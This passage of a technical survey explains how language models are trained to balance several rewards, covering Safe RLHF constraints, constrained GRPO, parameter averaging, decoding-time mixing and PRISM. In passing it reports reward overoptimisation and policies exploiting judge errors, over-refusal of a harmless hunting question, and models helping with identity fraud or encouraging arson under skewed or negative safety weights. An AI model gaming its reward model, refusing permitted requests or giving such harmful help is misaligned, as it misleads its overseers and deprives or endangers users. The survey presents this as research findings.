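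Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, in three rounds. Its Elo score rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness in human evaluations, and by 245 and 268 in GPT-4's. The share of harmful responses to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. The constraint doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the team collected new labels in each round and, from the second round, added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

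A first-round comparison with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the effect of the constraint. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. In theory, fixing the weight at the multiplier's final value should lead to the same optimum. Safe RLHF's advantage may therefore come from changing the weight during training, or from reaching a value that the seven weights missed.

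The constrained method still needed tuning. Between the first and second rounds, the team lowered the cost threshold from 0 to −3, halved the multiplier's starting value and quadrupled its step size.

The average also lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of +5, the average is −3.1, which satisfies a threshold of −3 even though one response in ten is harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will satisfy even the average constraint. Its own method therefore requires the constraint to hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average.

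### A target for each reward model

Constraints can also stop training from pushing a reward too far. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses them this way with several rewards at once. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains the method and reimplements it for a single reward model.

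The first step is to find the proxy point, the reward model score beyond which further gains no longer reflect real improvement. To find it, the 2025 team trained policies to maximise the reward model's score without a KL penalty and compared the scores with those of a more trusted "gold" model. The team repeated this several times and chose the most cautious value. In the second step, the policy stays as close as possible to its starting point while the multiplier brings the reward to its target.

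Suppose a reward model for style is reliable only up to a score of 0.7. A weighted sum keeps rewarding higher scores, including those that come from the reward model's mistakes, while a target of 0.7 removes the incentive to go further. But finding the target takes additional training runs and a better judge. The developer could also use that judge to decide when to stop training, as with Yang and colleagues' rubric runs.

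### Constraints in GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds multipliers to GRPO. Each cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so its average is the violation rate, and a threshold of 0.01 lets at most 1% of rollouts break the rule. A very safe response therefore can't cancel out a harmful one, as it can in Safe RLHF's average. The weights on the main reward and the constraints add up to 1.

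Girgis and colleagues normalise the reward and each cost separately, as GDPO does, before applying the multipliers, so that a high multiplier on a cost still has an effect when that cost has a small spread.

They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to drive in simulation. The benchmark multiplies its safety scores, so a single collision or departure from the road reduces a scene's score to zero. Constrained training aimed for 99% compliance with each of three safety rules. The table gives average scores out of 1.

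| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the benchmark score | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined before normalising | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| Constrained PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Training directly on the benchmark score made the model worse at the benchmark. The score works like a gate on the whole reward, since a rollout that leaves the road gets zero even if the rest of the driving is good. Liu and colleagues' gate is milder because it withholds only the secondary reward.

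Priorities also shifted during training as the multipliers changed. Compliance with the rule about staying on the road improved over roughly the first 1,000 steps, while progress along the route declined. At around 2,500 steps, after collisions had become more common, the multiplier for collisions rose sharply.

However, the model never reached its targets. It stayed on the road in 92.8% of real scenes and 83.0% of synthetic ones, up from 78.9% and 75.6% after supervised training. When GRPO normalised the combined total, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum and left hardly any weight on the main reward, but compliance was still below target.

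Girgis and colleagues also trained language models on school maths problems. The main reward was for short answers, with constraints on correctness, format and giving a whole number. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 71.2% of answers right, compared with 62.9% for GDPO, with answers of almost the same length. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 88.7% and 76.8%, but the constrained model's answers were twice as long as GDPO's. The comparison leaves out GDPO with a gate on the length reward, which would also have stopped the policy from earning that reward with wrong answers.

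Researchers disagree about whether to normalise penalties for breaking a constraint. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents with a spending limit and gives each budget its own multiplier, λ, which rises when too many attempts overspend. It leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because that changes the gradient of the Lagrangian. The division would penalise a violation more heavily in groups where violations are rare, so λ would no longer set the same penalty across groups. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't preserve the original objective exactly, but argue that it makes training more stable.

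*AP-GRPO* (2026), a method for reconstructing impaired speech, combines a gate with a multiplier by adding the logarithm of a graded gate to the other reward. A response that scores badly on the gate loses a lot of reward, but the policy can still learn from the other reward, which a strict gate would withhold.

### Setting the number, and missing it

The three methods ask developers for different numbers and fail in different ways.

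| Method | Number to set | Source of instability | If the policy can't meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Pass mark | Scores close to the pass mark | It gets no secondary reward |
| Penalty | Price of a violation | Few, since the price is fixed | It keeps paying the penalty |
| Constraint | Acceptable level of violations | Price and policy react to each other with a delay | The price keeps rising |

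An acceptable violation rate is usually the easiest of these numbers to discuss with people outside the training team. "At most 1% of replies may give unsafe advice" is clearer than a penalty of 0.6. But the developer still has to choose how quickly the multiplier changes. Violations continue for a long time if it changes too slowly, but if it changes too quickly it can overshoot, making the policy too cautious until the multiplier falls again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates to the policy and the multiplier so that the final policy provably converges. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) avoids the interaction between these updates by returning to a fixed penalty.

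An impossible constraint can do more damage than an impossible gate. Suppose the average cost in the Safe RLHF example stays at −1 whatever the policy does. The multiplier grows from 0.5 to 2.2 after 20 steps, to 9 after 25 and to more than 80 after 27. By then, the cost has almost 99% of the weight, and helpfulness has practically no effect on training. An assistant trained this way would probably refuse too much. Capping the multiplier prevents this, but once the multiplier reaches the cap, the constraint is just a fixed penalty.

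When a language model is the judge, a threshold may be impossible to meet only because the judge makes mistakes. If a judge flagged 5% of safe replies as unsafe, even a policy that gave only safe replies could not meet a limit of 1%. The penalty weight would keep rising unless the policy learned to exploit the judge's errors. Developers should therefore measure how often the judge flags good replies before they choose a threshold, and set the threshold above that rate.

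## Training for many trade-offs and choosing one at the time of use

The weights, gates and constraints described so far all fix the trade-off during training. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard RLHF commits a model to one average preference, chosen by the developer. A user who wants a different balance needs a different model, and training one for every balance takes a lot of compute. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), Lee, Cho and Park needed eleven training runs and 102 GPU hours to cover eleven balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. Methods that need less compute train once, or once per reward, and leave the choice of reward weights until someone uses the model.

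### Averaging the parameters of separate models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one model, train a separate copy on each reward, and then average the copies' parameters:

θ = λ_1 θ_1 + … + λ_m θ_m,

where θ_k stands for the parameters of the copy trained on reward k, and the weights λ_k are non-negative and add up to 1. If a parameter is 0.30 in the knowledge model and 0.10 in the style model, a weight of 0.75 on knowledge sets it to 0.25. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than either copy.

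Averaging the copies' parameters could easily have produced a useless model, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. The method relies on linear mode connectivity, which here means that for every reward and every λ, the averaged model should score at least the weighted average of the two copies' scores. For example, if the copies score 0.9 and 0.3 for knowledge, the model halfway between them should score at least 0.6. Rame and colleagues found that this was true for tasks including summarisation, image captioning and simulated walking. The copies have to start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it. Networks trained from scratch do not have the property.

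*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how averaging can fail. An attention layer multiplies two sets of parameters, Q and K. Reversing the sign of both leaves their product unchanged, so the model behaves the same. But the average of Q and −Q is zero, so two models with identical behaviour can have a useless average. Copies that stay close to a shared starting point are unlikely to differ this much. But Shi and colleagues also prove that the best policy for a given set of reward weights may not be any average of the specialists.

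Averaging can come close to retraining. Rame and colleagues compared the two on summaries, using a version of hypervolume in which lower is better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and retraining scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, averaging scored 1.176 and retraining scored 1.186. Averaging needed only two training runs for each dataset.

### Telling one policy which trade-off to make

A single policy can also learn to follow weights given as input. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) does this without reinforcement learning. It scores every response in a dataset with several reward models, writes the scores into the prompt, and fine-tunes the model to produce the response from that prompt. The model learns what low-scoring and high-scoring responses look like, so a user can ask for high scores.

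Few responses in an ordinary dataset score well on every reward, so in a second stage the model writes new responses to prompts with high reward targets. Training discards the new responses that fall below a threshold on every reward.

A user's weights still have to become target scores. With m rewards, any reward with a weight of at least 1/m gets its maximum as the target. A reward with a smaller weight w gets the target

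min + m · w · (max − min).

If the weights are 0.8 on knowledge and 0.2 on style, the prompt specifies the maximum knowledge score and a style score 40% of the way up its range.

He and colleagues also put the weights in the prompt, but they train with PPO and add a penalty when the average rewards differ too much from the weights. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the user asks for 0.8 on knowledge and 0.2 on style, the penalty could discourage a style score of 0.9 even if the knowledge score does not fall. The objective also includes a weighted sum of the rewards, which favours the higher style score.

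Panacea, a method from 2024, builds the user's reward weights into the model instead of the prompt. It uses a form of LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains small additions to them. According to Lee and colleagues, the user's weights become singular values in these additions, so each weight scales one component of the change to the model. Raising a weight from 0.2 to 0.8 makes its component four times as strong in every adapted layer.

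In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) put randomly drawn weights at the start of each prompt. In their method, MO-ODPO, the policy writes two responses to the prompt, reward models score both, and DPO trains the policy to prefer the one with the higher weighted sum. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the first wins by 0.78 to 0.48. With the weights reversed, the second wins by 0.72 to 0.42. Because the preferred response can change with the weights, the policy has to learn to use them.

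The results depend on how often training draws each set of weights. On a dataset of conversations, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, drawing mostly even weights led the policy to give nearly the same balance whatever the prompt specified. Gupta and colleagues found a suitable setting for each dataset by trying several.

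Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, shifts the draws during training towards the weights under which the policy currently scores worst. A low score does not always mean that training has neglected those weights, because even the best possible policy may score low on some compromises. The table gives their results for helpfulness and harmlessness with Llama-2-7B. Bone Soups is a version of parameter averaging in which each specialist trains on an uneven mixture of rewards. The last column gives each method's weighted score under the weights where it does worst. The two score columns are averages over five runs.

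| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Worst weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

A single policy can therefore cover the range of trade-offs better than averaged specialists, though two of the three single-policy methods did worse than averaging. Lee and colleagues had to reimplement Panacea, which may have put Panacea at a disadvantage. They also rescored the responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context did far worse, probably because it had learned the quirks of the reward models used to train it. On summaries, where the two rewards hardly conflicted, MAESTRO and Bone Soups had almost the same hypervolume (1.48 and 1.47).

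### Combining predictions during decoding

Another option is to keep the specialist models separate and combine their predictions as they write. Under a KL penalty, the ideal policy for reward k is proportional to π_ref · exp(r_k / β). Raising each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

π_1^(w_1) · … · π_m^(w_m) ∝ π_ref · exp((w_1 r_1 + … + w_m r_m) / β),

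provided the weights add up to 1. The right-hand side is the ideal policy for the weighted sum, so perfect specialists would make further training unnecessary.

This formula applies to whole responses, but a model writes one token at a time. Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding, therefore takes a weighted sum of the models' logits at each step. Logits are the raw scores a model converts into probabilities for the next token, and summing them this way has the same effect as raising each model's probabilities to its weight and multiplying the results.

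The token-by-token version is only an approximation because it chooses each token without accounting for the tokens that could follow. Suppose two models each give a 50% chance to starting with A or B. After B, they give the same probabilities to every continuation. After A, one gives 99% to the first of two continuations and the other gives 99% to the second. With equal weights, the whole-response formula starts with A only 17% of the time, because the models' probabilities differ so much after A. The token-by-token version still starts with A half of the time.

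This method achieved a 12.8% higher combined reward than parameter averaging on conversations with three equally weighted rewards. Retraining on a weighted sum of the rewards balanced harmlessness and humour better. The specialist models can differ in size as long as they share a tokenizer, but all of them must run for every token.

### PRISM's derivation

PRISM, which Liang and colleagues published in July 2026, learns its specialists inside one model and adds a policy for what to avoid. It starts from an objective with a KL penalty:

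maximise E[α_1 R_1 + … + α_N R_N − γψ] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ μ).

Here R_k is a reward, α_k is its weight, μ is the reference policy, and η sets how far the new policy may move from it. The function ψ is large when any one of the rewards is low, and γ is the weight on this penalty. The weights must satisfy

α_1 + … + α_N − γ = 1.

As with any objective of this kind, the best policy is an exponential tilting of the reference policy:

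π* ∝ μ · exp(η(α_1 R_1 + … + α_N R_N − γψ)).

Because of the condition on the weights, μ equals μ^(α_1) · … · μ^(α_N) / μ^γ. Substituting this and grouping the terms gives

π* ∝ [μ · exp(ηR_1)]^(α_1) · … · [μ · exp(ηR_N)]^(α_N) / [μ · exp(ηψ)]^γ.

Each bracket in the numerator is, up to a constant, the ideal policy for one reward. Liang and colleagues call these the positive policies. The bracket in the denominator is the ideal policy for maximising ψ, so this negative policy learns to fail. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a weighted sum of logits for each token:

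z* = α_1 z_1 + … + α_N z_N − γ z_neg.

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible, and the policies give them the following logits.

| Policy | Logit for A | Logit for B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Safety | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| Negative | 1 | 0 | 73% |

With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness, 0.5 on safety and 0.1 on the negative policy, the logit for A is 0.6 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.1. The logit for B is 0.6 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 0 = 0.5. The difference of 0.6 gives A a probability of 65%. Changing the helpfulness weight to 0.3 and the safety weight to 0.8 makes the logits 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, which lowers A's probability to 43% without further training.

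Liang and colleagues' derivation shows that, in the ideal case, mixing policies is equivalent to mixing rewards, although their paper's title recommends mixing policies instead. The combined policy is the optimum for a weighted sum of the rewards, minus the penalty ψ. Any advantage of mixing policies has to come from that penalty or from how well the policies learn in practice.

### How PRISM trains several policies in one model

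A separate model for each reward would use a lot of memory, so PRISM uses one language model with a different learned prefix for each policy. A prefix is a short sequence of numbers that the model processes like extra tokens in the prompt. The combined policy generates a group of rollouts, and each positive policy is trained on them with a GRPO loss based on its own reward.

For the negative policy, PRISM converts a rollout's advantage on each reward into a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ, takes the geometric mean of these numbers, and subtracts it from a constant c. Suppose a rollout has advantages of +1.5 for helpfulness and −1.5 for safety. The converted values are 0.82 and 0.18, and their geometric mean is 0.39. If c is 0.5, the rollout's advantage for the negative policy is +0.11, so that policy learns to imitate the rollout. An ordinary average of the two original advantages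 would be zero, which would hide the failure on safety. Training the negative policy changes only its prefix, so the shared model does not learn to produce bad responses.

The positive policies do not depend on the weights in the derivation, but they do in training, because the combined policy generates the rollouts and serves as the reference policy μ for the next step. A user who later chooses very different weights gets a combination that training never used.

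During use, the model runs every prefix in parallel. With three rewards there are four branches, so each token takes about four times as much computation as it would with a single policy. On Liang and colleagues' hardware, this increased the time per response only slightly, from 2.01 to 2.12 seconds. The extra computation would matter more in a busy service, because the additional branches take up capacity that could serve other users.

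### PRISM's results

Liang and colleagues trained three small models on multiple-choice science questions, with one reward for the correct answer and another for the required format. They tested the models on ScienceQA and the harder GPQA. The overall score averages format, accuracy and the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format. The baselines were GDPO and GRPO on either the sum or the product of the rewards.

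| Model | Overall, best baseline | Overall, PRISM | GPQA accuracy, best baseline (%) | GPQA accuracy, PRISM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 45.0 | 62.7 | 30.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.3 | 65.9 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 69.3 | 29.9 | 31.9 |

The paper gives PRISM's overall score for Qwen2.5-1.5B as 71.3, but one of the averages used to calculate it does not match its components. Correcting that average lowers the score to 65.9 and reduces PRISM's lead from 8.0 points to 2.6.

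The large gain for the DeepSeek model came mostly from format. On GPQA, 81.3% of its answers had the right format with PRISM, compared with 26.3% with GDPO, the best baseline overall. PRISM's GPQA accuracy was 2.2 points higher than the best baseline's, a difference of about ten questions. Every method lowered Qwen2.5-3B's GPQA accuracy from 33.9% before training, though PRISM lowered it least.

PRISM and GDPO performed similarly on tool calling. PRISM was 1.4 points ahead on format and 1.3 ahead on one measure of accuracy, but 0.2 behind on a stricter one. As the team added rewards for format and length, PRISM's correctness stayed nearly constant, while GDPO's clearly fell.

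To test helpfulness and safety, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on general instructions and scored its responses on three sets of prompts. Each cell gives the helpfulness score, then the harmlessness score.

| Prompts | GRPO on the sum | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.03, 3.49 | 2.95, 3.44 | 3.17, 3.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 3.03, 4.03 | 3.03, 4.02 | 3.14, 4.15 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.79, 6.34 | 4.79, 6.33 | 4.86, 6.36 |

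PRISM was better on both qualities in all three sets, but by at most 0.22 points. The same kinds of reward model supplied the training signal and the test scores, and neither people nor an independent judge compared the responses. The paper does not give scores for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether a lead of 0.1 is large compared with the total gain from training.

Liang and colleagues tested varying the weights only on tool calls. Each of the three rewards was highest when it had a weight of 0.55 and the others had 0.25. The weights could also change what the model did. When a user asked to buy two cinema tickets, the model bought them if correctness had the largest weight, but looked up showtimes if format or length did.

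### Whether separate policies avoid conflict

Liang and colleagues argue that PRISM reduces competition between rewards because each reward mainly updates its own policy. However, only the prefixes are separate, and every positive policy also updates the shared model, so opposing gradients still act on the same parameters. The team did not measure how often this happened.

Their ablations suggest that separate policies help a little. Replacing the positive policies with a shared one lowered the format score on tool calls from 95.2% to 94.0% and strict accuracy from 36.2% to 34.4%. Removing the negative policy lowered them to 94.9% and 34.8%. These differences are small, so repeated runs would be useful.

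Fully separate models avoid conflicting gradients, but averaging them can give poor trade-offs. Gupta and colleagues trained specialists with online DPO and averaged their parameters. The specialists reached the highest scores on their own rewards, but the averaged models offered worse trade-offs than MO-ODPO because each specialist did poorly on the reward it was not trained on. A knowledge specialist, for example, is not trained to be knowledgeable while staying in character. PRISM samples its rollouts from the combined policy, so its training includes some of this. Strict accuracy fell to 34.6% when each policy generated its own rollouts.

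Any remaining conflict reappears when the model generates text. In the two-token example, the helpfulness policy favours A and the safety policy favours B, but the model can write only one. The weights on the two policies determine how often it writes each token.

### Who chooses the weights

The developer who trains the model decides which rewards exist and which weights are possible. A deployer (a company that builds a product on the model) can set a default for its customers, such as more weight on accuracy for a medical service or on style for a storytelling app. The user can then adjust the balance for a particular task. Software can also adjust it. *MATO* (2026) describes a method that gives neglected preferences more weight while the model writes, but keeps the weights near the user's initial choice.

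Length, tone and level of detail are good candidates for user control, since the user bears most of the consequences. Safety is different because a harmful answer can hurt people who had no say in the weights. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, someone asks how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, two of the three methods shown gave practical help with the fraud, while the third, MO-ODPO, advised against it. With the weights reversed, all three declined.

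Users can also set the weights outside the intended range and get harmful behaviour without anyone having trained a harmful model. Shi and colleagues combined a model trained for helpfulness with one trained for safety and gave the safety model a negative weight. As they lowered this weight from 0 to −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the combined model encouraged arson.

A deployer may not want to give safety the maximum weight either. When Lee and colleagues put all the weight on harmlessness, their model refused to name animals that people can hunt for fun. With equal weights, it listed several and told the user to check local laws and get a licence.

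As a compromise, a deployer can fix the safety weight and let users divide the rest. In PRISM, a deployer could set safety to 0.4 and the negative policy to 0.05, which leaves 0.65 for the user to split between detail and style. Rame and colleagues similarly favour "personalization within bounds". But a fixed weight does not guarantee a fixed level of safety, because the other policies may push harder towards a harmful answer under some user settings. The deployer therefore has to test the extremes of the permitted range as well as the default.

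A deployer who withholds control of the reward weights from users also has to enforce this technically. If the model reads its reward weights from the prompt, a user may be able to type in new ones, so the deployer needs to train it to ignore weights in the user's message. The deployer can't restrict people who run the specialist models on their own computers, since they can combine the models with any weights they like.
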